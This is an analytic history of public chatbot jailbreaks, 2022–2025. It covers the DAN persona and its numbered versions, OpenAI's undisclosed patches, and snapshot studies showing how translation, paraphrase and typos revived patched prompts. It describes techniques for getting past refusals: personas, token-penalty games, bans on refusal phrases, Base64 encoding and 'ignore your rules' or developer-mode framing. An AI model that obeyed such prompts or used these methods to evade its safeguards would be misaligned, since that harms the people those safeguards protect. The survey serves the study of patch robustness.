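# How Public Chatbot Jailbreaks Were Patched and Came Back, 2022–2025

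## Refusals, jailbreaks and what counts as a patch

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chatbot answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Users began posting jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers blocked the prompts they found, users and researchers altered them, and the altered versions often worked. Between 2022 and 2025, this cycle involved four main kinds of attack: role-play prompts such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), character strings generated by computer search, very long prompts full of invented dialogues, and general-purpose jailbreaks against chatbots that use a second model to screen messages. A developer can build a fix only from the attacks it has seen, so the fix's value depends on how many unseen attacks it also stops.

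### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model mostly continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to decline harmful requests, a process called refusal training.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its reasoning models to follow a safety policy. In a supervised stage, developers give a model a request together with the written policy and record its answer. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the chatbot on the remaining answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. In a reinforcement learning stage,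 the chatbot writes its own answers and is rewarded for refusing or complying when it should.

This training teaches the model a boundary between kinds of request, and the wording of a request can move it across that boundary. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when a question about firing a pyrotechnic charge read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a second prompt asked for the same information more bluntly. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed the reward to *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores the answer's helpfulness and *s* its safety, both from 0 to 1. The reward now depends much more on the content of the answer than on the wording of the request. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and gets a reward of 0, while a harmless, partly useful one with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6.

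Neither version removes a model's abilities. Safety training teaches the model to use them selectively, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) puts it, and experiments on open models support this. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers forced each answer to open with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1% without any safety training. They also compared trained and untrained models token by token on harmful answers and found the largest differences in the first few tokens, so refusal training had mainly changed how answers begin. Six steps of further fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, far too little to teach the subject matter, raised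 the chat version's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Stronger models keep more of their abilities when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much larger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model, which researchers call unlearning, would be the direct remedy, but so far it does not hold well. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) reports that models can relearn the removed material after a little fine-tuning, even on harmless and unrelated data.

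### Payloads and success rates

Most jailbreak prompts combine a payload, which is the forbidden request, with an exploit, which is text meant to get that request answered. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) formalizes malicious prompts this way. On JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks in 2023, a popular prompt would end in a blank for the user's request.

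A universal jailbreak works with many different requests. DAN was one, since users could attach it to almost any request, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Other jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests. A jailbreak, universal or not, transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another.

Suppose a tester has ten forbidden requests, or payloads, that Model A refuses when asked plainly. The tester puts each one in the same jailbreak, and Model A answers eight. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of payloads that a model answers under a given attack, is 80%. Model B, from another company, answers three of the ten, so its ASR is 30% and the attack transfers weakly.

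Whether this jailbreak is universal on Model A depends on the tester's threshold, so a finding of "no universal jailbreak" means little without it. *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit FAR.AI, requires an attack success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse, so a jailbreak that reached 80% in one area would qualify. A bug-bounty test for Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* counted a jailbreak only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten forbidden queries, so one that got answers to eight would not qualify.

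The number of attempts also matters, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) collected ten answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the judge scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. If a jailbreak has a 20% chance of working on each try, a test with one try per payload gives an ASR of about 20%. If the tester allows ten independent tries, which an attacker can usually make, and counts any success, the expected ASR is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

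### Two reasons why refusal training fails

Most later work builds on the account in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* proposes two causes of successful jailbreaks and uses each to construct new attacks, which it tests on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (authorized attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses).

They call the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would violate one of the first two aims. One such attack tells the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then very unlikely to come next. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful requests under this attack, and 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with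 a neutral greeting. Another attack sets rules that exclude the usual language of refusal. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests under those rules, and 0% when the researchers reversed them. DAN exploited the same conflict by giving dense instructions for playing a character and a fixed opening for each reply. The finding by Qi and colleagues that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply fits this explanation well.

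The second cause, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model understands some inputs that it was never trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* gives the example of Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. When harmful requests were encoded in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, since it mostly could not decode the text. The more capable models were therefore more vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix either problem, because the conflict lies in the training objective and each new ability needs its own safety training.

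The comparisons with altered attacks support this account, but GPT-4 and Claude were closed models, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged having only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. They also treated safety training more or less as a single method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three open models and found that the method changes how a model computes refusal internally. None of the methods combined all three properties they wanted, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behavior that small edits can correct. More broadly, CNAS notes that a model approximates the line between allowed and forbidden from examples, and no such approximation is perfect, so gaps are to be expected.

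### Where a developer can make a patch

A patch is any change a developer makes to stop a known jailbreak. The crudest kind is an exact-string filter, which checks the prompt or the answer against a list of forbidden character sequences. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) lists blocklists among the company's detection tools, alongside classifiers and other systems. Developers can add an entry without retraining the model, so this is the quickest patch to make and to undo.

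ChatGPT users encountered a filter of this type in late 2024, though its purpose had nothing to do with jailbreaks. The chatbot stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain people's names, and an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database traced this to a hard-coded filter on the output. TechSpot reported that spelling a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it did not get around the block, as expected if the filter checks the finished text. IFLScience's *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name David Mayer* showed that ChatGPT would write "David Meyer" but not "David Mayer", because a filter like this only matches a sequence of characters. The block on Mayer later disappeared, while five other names stayed blocked.

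A guard classifier, a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of the chatbot, can catch a paraphrased attack because it can respond to meaning. It is also fairly quick to change. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week, and *Rapid Response* (2024) describes classifiers that adapt after a handful of observed attacks. A developer can also shift the threshold without collecting new examples. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, by widening what it calls the safety margin, which also blocks more harmless requests. But a classifier cannot flag a harmful request it cannot decode, such as one in Base64, even if the chatbot can read it. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

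Retraining the chatbot is the slowest way to patch a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues observe that retraining takes so much time and money that a deployed model's safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows for cases that exploit a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch. The advantage of retraining is that the model uses the same understanding to refuse a request as to answer it. In principle it can therefore recognize a harmful request in any form it can read, but in practice it refuses reliably only on the kinds of input that the new training covered.

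Any of these changes can leave the underlying weakness in place. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post from November 2023, borrows a distinction from computer security between an exploit, which is one attack, and a vulnerability, which is the flaw that makes it possible. The researchers had found a repetitive prompt that caused ChatGPT to output text it had memorized in training. They wrote that OpenAI could stop that prompt from working with a filter or some training, but the model would still hold the memorized text and be open to very different exploits.

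### Four steps of patch generalization

Patch generalization is how far a patch made for known jailbreaks also stops ones the developer has not seen. It can be graded by how much the attacker has to change:

1. **The same text.** The attacker sends the known jailbreak as it was, perhaps with a new payload.
2. **A rewording.** The attacker swaps words, spellings or the order of sentences, and the original remains recognizable.
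3. **The same technique in new text.** The attacker writes a fresh prompt on the old principle, such as a new fictional character with different rules.
4. **A different technique.** The attacker gives up role play, say, and encodes the request.

A jailbreak has recurred when a variant of it works after the patch. A variant is either a rewording of the original prompt or a new prompt that uses the same principle. A different technique that works is a new attack, which shows the limit of the patch but is not a recurrence.

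An exact-string filter blocks only identical text, so a reworded jailbreak can get past it. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks before testing them because they expected that companies had patched the widely shared wording but that the same mechanism would work in new text. They counted more than 100 million possible combinations of 67 basic techniques.

The patch to Claude v1.3 went further. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. Of the four popular role-play prompts they tried from JailbreakChat, three never succeeded and the fourth succeeded on 9% of requests, while the most successful of the four on GPT-4 worked on 75%. The training evidently covered role play as a technique, though somewhat too broadly, since Claude also refused a harmless question asked through the same kind of prompt. It did little against an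 attack that combined several simple methods, including Base64, which succeeded on 84% of requests. At least one attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

The boundaries between the steps are not sharp. Enough rewording produces a new text, and what counts as a different technique depends on how narrowly one defines the term. Asking for an agreeable opening and banning refusal words are separate techniques by most counts, but both exploit competing objectives, so a patch that addressed this shared cause could stop both.

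### Why outsiders have to infer patches

Companies seldom announce which jailbreaks they have blocked, or how. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, trace much of this to confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's bounty program for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without consent, even after they are resolved. OpenAI's program requires confidentiality for all prompts, completions and findings. The companies also grade severity by unpublished criteria and set their own timetables for fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report jailbreaks themselves and want the rules changed, but they quote the companies' own terms. They credit Anthropic with one exception, its channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5, which lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing.

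Everyone else has to infer patches from behavior by sending the same jailbreaks with the same payloads on two dates and comparing the attack success rates. A drop may mean a patch, or it may be chance, because answers to the same prompt vary so much. The result may also depend on how the tester accesses the model. The name filter of 2024 cut off answers in ChatGPT but did not affect OpenAI's API. Models also change for reasons unrelated to any particular jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack rose markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and that a minor update then lost most of the gain, which the version number did not indicate.

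Wei and colleagues limited the problem by collecting all their data on each model within six days. To make comparisons over months, researchers rely on snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions of a model that remain available after newer ones appear. If an old snapshot still answers a jailbreak and a newer one refuses it, the change is probably in the model. If the same snapshot starts to refuse, the change is more likely in a filter or classifier around it.

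## December 2022 to mid-2023: DAN and its numbered versions

In ChatGPT's first weeks, users could get around its refusals by telling it to ignore its rules, as Getahun reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). They traded more elaborate methods on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, where many posts showed how to turn the chatbot into an "evil" character. DAN came from a 22-year-old engineering student who posted there as walkerspider and gave reporters only his first name, Walker. He wanted a neutral character that would ignore the restrictions without being told to be bad, and he spent about an hour and a half testing wordings.

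Walker's prompt asked ChatGPT to answer every question twice, once as itself and once as DAN, an AI free of its usual rules. When he asked about Hitler, ChatGPT replied as itself that it had no opinions, and as DAN it called Hitler "a product of his time". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), Walker and others also got ChatGPT to blame the CIA for Kennedy's assassination and to explain how to pull out someone's teeth as painfully as possible.

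The post dates from mid-December 2022, though the exact day is unclear. In Walker's first screenshot, reproduced in Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless*, ChatGPT gives the date as December 14, but it had no way to look up the date. Know Your Meme's entry *ChatGPT DAN* dates the first guide to December 15 and credits a different user, Seabout. But the prompt in that entry is titled "The Human version of DAN", which suggests it adapted an existing persona, and the Post, Kotaku and Getahun all credit Walker.

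### The numbered versions

Within days, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions, including ones about covid-19, even as DAN, and that reminding it to stay in character no longer helped. Reddit users changed the wording until the prompt worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Most of the early dates below come from Know Your Meme, and the accounts of failures come from what users posted on Reddit or told journalists.

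| Version | Date | What users said had stopped working | What the new version changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mid-December 2022 | | A character without rules, answering alongside ChatGPT |
| 2.0 | December 16, 2022 | Unspecified problems with the original | A revised prompt by the user AfSchool |
| 2.5 | Soon afterwards | Words such as "inappropriate" in the prompt made ChatGPT drop the character | New wording to avoid them |
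| 3.0 | January 9, 2023 | Jailbreaks in general, after a reported crackdown by OpenAI | Not documented |
| 5.0 | February 4, 2023 | Asking ChatGPT to "pretend" to be DAN | Full immersion in the role and a token penalty |
| 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN") | February 7, 2023 | 5.0, which seemed less willing to keep up the role | Revised token rules in 6.0; a prompt of only a few lines in SAM |
| DAN Heavy | Later in 2023 | Nothing in particular | A new character with a ban on common refusal phrases |

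None of these accounts describes version 4.0. The best documented version is 5.0, by a user called SessionGloomy, who kept the opening of 2.0 and added a game. DAN began with 35 tokens, lost four for each refusal and would die if it ran out. (These tokens were points, not the units of text that a model predicts.) ChatGPT did not need to keep count. In one exchange that Know Your Meme reproduces, the user announced after a refusal that DAN was down to 31 tokens, and ChatGPT answered. A tweet about the prompt on February 5 drew almost 7,300 likes in a day.

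By the definitions used here, nearly every replacement was a variant. Versions 2.0 and 2.5 reworded the original, while 5.0 and SAM used largely new text for the same technique, a character exempt from the rules. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes other users who kept the technique but dropped the name, using personas called PACO and Based. If OpenAI had patched the earlier prompts, the patches blocked little beyond the wording of those prompts.

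The version numbers are a poor count of patches, however, because some users published new versions for other reasons. SessionGloomy told Getahun that DAN 5.0 was partly a test of how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. In Pero's *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, the same user says that DAN Heavy came about because no new version had appeared for a while. After DAN 5.0, users were going through numbers so fast that SessionGloomy proposed calling the next one 5.5.

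### Why a persona could override refusal training

The competing objectives that Wei and colleagues describe partly explain why DAN worked, but it is less clear why a fictional character would affect a model's answers so strongly.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI explains that a language model is too small to memorize its training text, so it has to learn a compact model of who is writing to predict the next word. A prompt that establishes a writer who always says yes therefore changes the prediction of everything that follows. On this view, the persona itself is the jailbreak. The computer scientist Luis Ceze gave the Post a similar explanation of the token penalty, saying that ChatGPT produced a frightened, compliant reply because that is a plausible response to a death threat, and that this required no actual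 fear.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said in early 2023 that ChatGPT had learned in training not to assume an identity it did not have. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal added that the people rating its answers had come to prefer those that did not pretend. DAN often worked even though it asked for the behavior that raters had marked down.

OpenAI could not simply train the chatbot to refuse all role play, because users have many harmless reasons to ask for it. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared jailbreak prompts with ordinary prompts by meaning and found that most of the jailbreaks were close to requests for game characters and stories. They concluded that a detector based on meaning would have trouble telling jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

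Walker's prompt asked for two answers, one as ChatGPT and one as DAN, which may also have helped. Refusal training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a reply, and this format let ChatGPT use those tokens to refuse as itself, then start again as DAN. Another early jailbreak, Ranti, asked for a lecture on OpenAI's policies before the forbidden answer, which would have had a similar effect. No one tested this explanation on the ChatGPT of the time, though, and the two-answer format was not essential, since Seabout's version asked only for DAN's answer.

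### What OpenAI said it was doing

OpenAI declined to discuss DAN with the Post or Vice. Its fullest account of its work on jailbreaks came in March, when Heaven published interviews with four of the people who built ChatGPT as *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). OpenAI had already updated the chatbot several times since November, and its researchers were using a method called adversarial training, in which one chatbot writes text meant to make another break its rules. When an attack succeeds, the researchers add it to ChatGPT's training data, hoping the next version will resist it.

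OpenAI used jailbreaks from the public in the same way. In the weeks after launch, its staff went through the worst examples people had found, some of them viral on Twitter and others sent in quietly. "When we find jailbreaks, we add them to our training and testing data," Agarwal said. She conceded that it was still quite easy to write a prompt that bypassed a refusal. Leike expected targeted adversarial training to make jailbreaking much harder but did not know whether the problem would ever go away entirely.

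Unlike a list of prompts copied from Reddit, an attacking chatbot can write many versions of a trick before any user does, so a model trained on its output should better resist rewordings and new characters. The model remains exposed to techniques the attacker never tries. Leyla Hujer of Preamble, a safety company that worked with OpenAI and also set one model to attack another, told Tech Monitor that preventing jailbreaks altogether would be hard because human language is so complex. The interviews with Heaven describe OpenAI's method but give no success rates from before or after the training, so they don't show how well it worked.

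Outsiders saw some effect when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Vaibhav Kumar, a student who had found a way to hide a forbidden request inside a programming task, told Tech Monitor that his method still worked on the new model, though the output was a little less toxic. In Metz's *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023), a prompt that cast ChatGPT as an evil confidant got the older model to explain how to pick a lock but seemed to work only occasionally on GPT-4. These impressions come from a few tries, but they at least compare two models that OpenAI acknowledged were different.

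Reporting a jailbreak did not guarantee a response. Kumar emailed OpenAI about his and heard nothing until his prompts had spread on Reddit and Twitter. The AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury told Fortune (2023) that the process was "scattershot," and that after a jailbreak went viral, a fix might follow if the problem was bad enough or the person complaining was influential. Besides patching jailbreaks, OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies. In April 2023 its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was considering a bounty program for finding weak spots.

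### Patches, updates and luck

OpenAI never confirmed that it had patched any particular version of DAN. Each supposed patch in the chronology rests on users' reports or on a journalist's inference from them:

- **December 2022.** Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes he had found. The Post reports this as a suspicion.
- **January 2023.** Know Your Meme states as fact that OpenAI cracked down around the time of DAN 3.0, but gives no evidence for it.
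- **February 2023.** SessionGloomy wrote that DAN 5.0 "may have been nerfed, possibly directly by OpenAI" and added, "I haven't confirmed this", as quoted by Tangermann in *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*. Vice wrote only that OpenAI "appears" to have caught on.

The reports have some value because several people noticed the same changes, such as the refusals about covid-19 or the failure of the word "pretend", which one person's bad luck would not explain. OpenAI also had frequent opportunities to make changes. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. But weekly updates also make it harder to identify a patch, since any of them could have changed how ChatGPT handled role play without anyone at OpenAI having looked at DAN.

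Timing is another reason for doubt. DAN 2.0 appeared within about two days of the original, and complaints about 5.0 came within about three days of its release. Agarwal said that jailbreaks, once found, feed into "a future model", which sounds slower than that. A filter could have been added in that time, but the evidence does not fit a block on the name DAN. On February 6, some users suspected that ChatGPT had learned to ignore the name, but when Vice tried the prompt at about that time, ChatGPT accepted the role and then refused to reveal a government secret "even as DAN".

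Journalists who tried DAN in February 2023 got such different results that chance must have played a large part. CNBC's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) reports that ChatGPT as DAN praised Donald Trump and wrote a violent haiku, but refused to make it more violent and stopped answering as DAN after a few more questions. CNBC concluded that the jailbreak worked "sporadically at best". In Business Insider's *Reddit users have created a ChatGPT alter-ego*, DAN answered a question about making crack cocaine. Gorrell's *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* reports that ChatGPT readily took on the role but would not help steal candy from a gas station. The testers used different payloads and few attempts, so their results cannot show that DAN became less effective over time.

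Gorrell also noticed that for every Reddit comment saying the prompt worked, two said it did not. As an illustration, if this reflected a one-in-three success rate on each independent try, a user who had just seen DAN work would have a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of failing on the next three tries, even if OpenAI had changed nothing. On a forum with almost 200,000 subscribers, this would have happened to plenty of people on any given day, and some would have posted that OpenAI had patched the prompt. The screenshots that made a version famous also showed only its successes, so new users were bound to find it less reliable than it had looked.

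Shen and colleagues later tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT snapshots, and their results are much better evidence of patching than users' reports from the time.

### The community behind the replacements

In early 2023, Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up JailbreakChat, a site where users could see which jailbreaks worked. He collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own. Visitors could submit more, try the ones on the site and vote on how well they worked. Shen and colleagues found 79 jailbreaks there, dating from February to May 2023, after which the site stopped updating.

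Those 79 were a small part of what was in circulation. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord (a chat platform) and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labeled them that way. As a check, three people independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

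The collection's jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT begin only in February 2023, so it misses Walker's original post. Its earliest DAN prompt is from January 8, on another forum. The collection is therefore a better guide to how the community worked once DAN was famous than to how it began.

Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most prolific, a Discord account, posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. When a developer patched a prompt from one of these accounts, its author was likely to notice and try again.

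To see how prompts descended from one another, Shen and colleagues counted the fewest single-character edits needed to turn each jailbreak into every other one, then sorted similar prompts into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups lasted 42 days and were shared by two accounts, while the 11 larger groups lasted 208 days and were shared by 24 accounts. The researchers suggest that the larger groups lasted longer because their prompts were more effective. Users share prompts that work and write variants of them, while most others disappear soon after they appear.

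The group containing the original DAN and its close variants involved 39 accounts and lasted from January to October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's continued patching may have ended it, although users may also have moved on to something better. Three other large groups also have "dan" among their most characteristic terms, but their text differed enough for the method to separate them. The persona thus survived through both edits to the old prompt and new prompts written around the same character.

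Jailbreaks also became longer and more varied. Prompts in the basic DAN group averaged 426 tokens. Those in a group that appeared in February 2023 averaged 934 because they combined several techniques, such as telling ChatGPT to disregard earlier instructions, claiming that a special developer mode was on and requiring it to invent an answer if it had none. Across the whole collection, jailbreak length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models with stronger safeguards. The timing is consistent with users adding material to get past each update, but does not prove it.

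Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites such as FlowGPT, where users post prompts of all kinds, supplied more than 75%. Before that, a new family of jailbreaks reached such sites an average of 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord, which gave OpenAI some time to find it on an open forum. Some Discord users tried to prevent this by asking others not to repost their prompts publicly. One group of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

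## 2023: ChatGPT updates and jailbreak detectors tested over time

Complaints on Reddit were not enough to show whether OpenAI had patched DAN, but a controlled test was possible because OpenAI kept several snapshots of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues sent jailbreaks from their own collection to three of these snapshots.

### The same prompts on three snapshots

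The researchers took five jailbreaks from each of the 11 large groups in the collection: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest of its group, and two chosen at random. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, including fraud, malware and personal legal advice. They asked all 390 questions five times with each of the 55 prompts, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They also tested 129 prompts drawn at random from the small groups. ChatGLM, an open model, labeled whether each reply answered the question, and its labels matched the researchers' on about 90% of a sample of 400.

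The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the three snapshots, which date from March 1, June 13 and November 6, 2023.

| | March | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked plainly, without a jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Large groups, average prompt | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Large groups, best prompt | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Small groups, average prompt | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
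| Small groups, best prompt | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) also found that GPT-3.5 was almost as easy to jailbreak in June as in March, although OpenAI had been adding jailbreaks to its training data since the first weeks after launch. The paper combined 100 sensitive questions with AIM, the persona prompt with the most votes on JailbreakChat, and people labeled every answer. GPT-3.5 answered 100% of the questions in March and 96% in June, while GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%. OpenAI may have worked harder on its newer model, or GPT-4 may have learned more from the same examples.

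By November the jailbreaks had mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 too. In March, 37 of the 55 prompts from the large groups had an ASR above 80%. On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 were below 10%, including some that had been the most effective. The 129 obscure prompts from the small groups did nearly as badly. Fifty had exceeded 80% in March, but only three did in November, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT. Either OpenAI had collected jailbreaks very widely or its patch also stopped many it had not collected.

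With no jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the "forbidden" questions (the table's first row), because OpenAI's policy restricted many things that the model did not refuse. In March it answered 96.7% of the plain questions about political lobbying but 0.7% of those about fraud. The average with a jailbreak was 10.3% in November, so a user who attached a typical jailbreak got far fewer answers than one who asked without it.

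### What the November patch reacted to

Shen and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that no longer worked and replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one, such as the result of 1 + 1. The November snapshot still refused, which suggests that the text around the question triggered the refusal. They inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves without announcing it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had also refused a harmless question inside a role-play prompt.

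Developers can easily target a patch like this because they can collect the prompts that circulate online and teach the model or a classifier to recognize them. Most of these prompts resemble ordinary role-play requests, so the November snapshot may have refused some of those requests too, but the test did not cover them.

The safeguard was probably either part of the November model's training or a classifier that screened prompts for that snapshot only. A filter in front of every model does not fit the evidence, because the older snapshots kept answering jailbreaks after the November one came out. OpenAI ran a short-lived check on ChatGPT's output in autumn 2023, but there would be no reason for an output check to block the answer "2".

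Chance differences between models are unlikely to explain why the average ASR in the GPT-3.5 test fell by 85% between June and November, though they can be large for a single prompt. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained small models several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in just 27% of pairs, so anyone who follows one famous prompt across snapshots could mistake a chance difference for a patch. But the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on the other, a much smaller drop than in the GPT-3.5 test.

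The measured size of the patch depends heavily on how successes are counted. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) ran prompts from the same collection on the same three snapshots, but tried 24 different prompts on each question and counted a success if any of them worked. By this measure the ASR fell much more gently, from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. As with repeated tries of a single prompt, small chances add up. If 24 independent prompts each work 3% of the time, at least one of them will work in about 52% of cases.

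The 51.3% figure combines very different results by topic. In November at least one of the 24 prompts succeeded on every question about legal opinions and political lobbying, but on only 10% of those about illegal activity and 6.7% of those about fraud. The patch worked best on the questions that GPT-3.5 was most likely to refuse in the first place. It did little against a different technique, in which Takemoto had the chatbot itself rephrase each question in milder terms, with no persona or invented rules. Its success rate stayed above 80% on all three snapshots.

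Many programmers did not get the patch until the following year. Programs that requested GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API without specifying a dated version received the June snapshot until February 16, 2024, when OpenAI switched them to a newer one. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), which shares several authors with the three-snapshot test, retested a range of attacks every two weeks around that time. Human-written jailbreaks lost most of their effectiveness at the switch, while three automated attacks that write new text for each request stayed fairly stable. Success rates also changed slightly after the switch, although the version number stayed the same.

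*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on eight GPT models and found that newer models were generally less vulnerable than older ones, most clearly within one model family.

### How much rewording undid

If the November patch reacted to the wording of a prompt, rewording the prompt should make the patch less effective. Shen and colleagues tested this by translating the jailbreaks into Chinese and back with a translation program, having an older GPT-3.5 snapshot paraphrase them under two different instructions, and introducing random typos into 1%, 5% or 10% of the words. None of these methods requires skill or knowledge of the safeguard. The results on the November snapshot follow, with the average number of rewordings needed to beat the original prompt's ASR.

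| Rewording | Average ASR | Rewordings needed | Best prompt's ASR | Rewordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | | 47.7% | |
| Translation and back | 34.4% | 8.8 | 60.0% | 3.3 |
| Paraphrase, first instruction | 37.6% | 8.4 | 68.7% | 3.3 |
| Paraphrase, second instruction | 35.9% | 8.8 | 71.4% | 1.6 |
| Typos in 1% of words | 26.9% | 9.1 | 51.7% | 2.7 |
| Typos in 5% of words | 38.8% | 7.1 | 77.8% | 1.7 |
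| Typos in 10% of words | 27.9% | 9.6 | 85.7% | 3.0 |

Every method raised both figures, so the patched jailbreaks had recurred. But the patch did more than match forbidden strings. A single typo defeats an exact-string filter, whereas typos in 1% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate only from 47.7% to 51.7%. The safeguard evidently still worked after light editing and weakened as the changes accumulated. On the scale of patch generalization set out earlier, it stopped the same text and some rewordings.

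The share of the patch's effect that rewording undid can be worked out by comparing the recovery with the original drop. The average ASR fell from 67.1% in June to 10.3% in November, a loss of 56.8 percentage points. Typos in 5% of the words brought it back to 38.8%, a gain of 28.5 points:

28.5 ÷ 56.8 ≈ 0.50

For the best prompt, the ASR fell from 99.7% to 47.7%, a loss of 52.0 points, and typos in 10% of the words recovered 38.0 of them:

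38.0 ÷ 52.0 ≈ 0.73

Rewording therefore undid about half of the patch's effect on the average prompt and about 73% of its effect on the best one.

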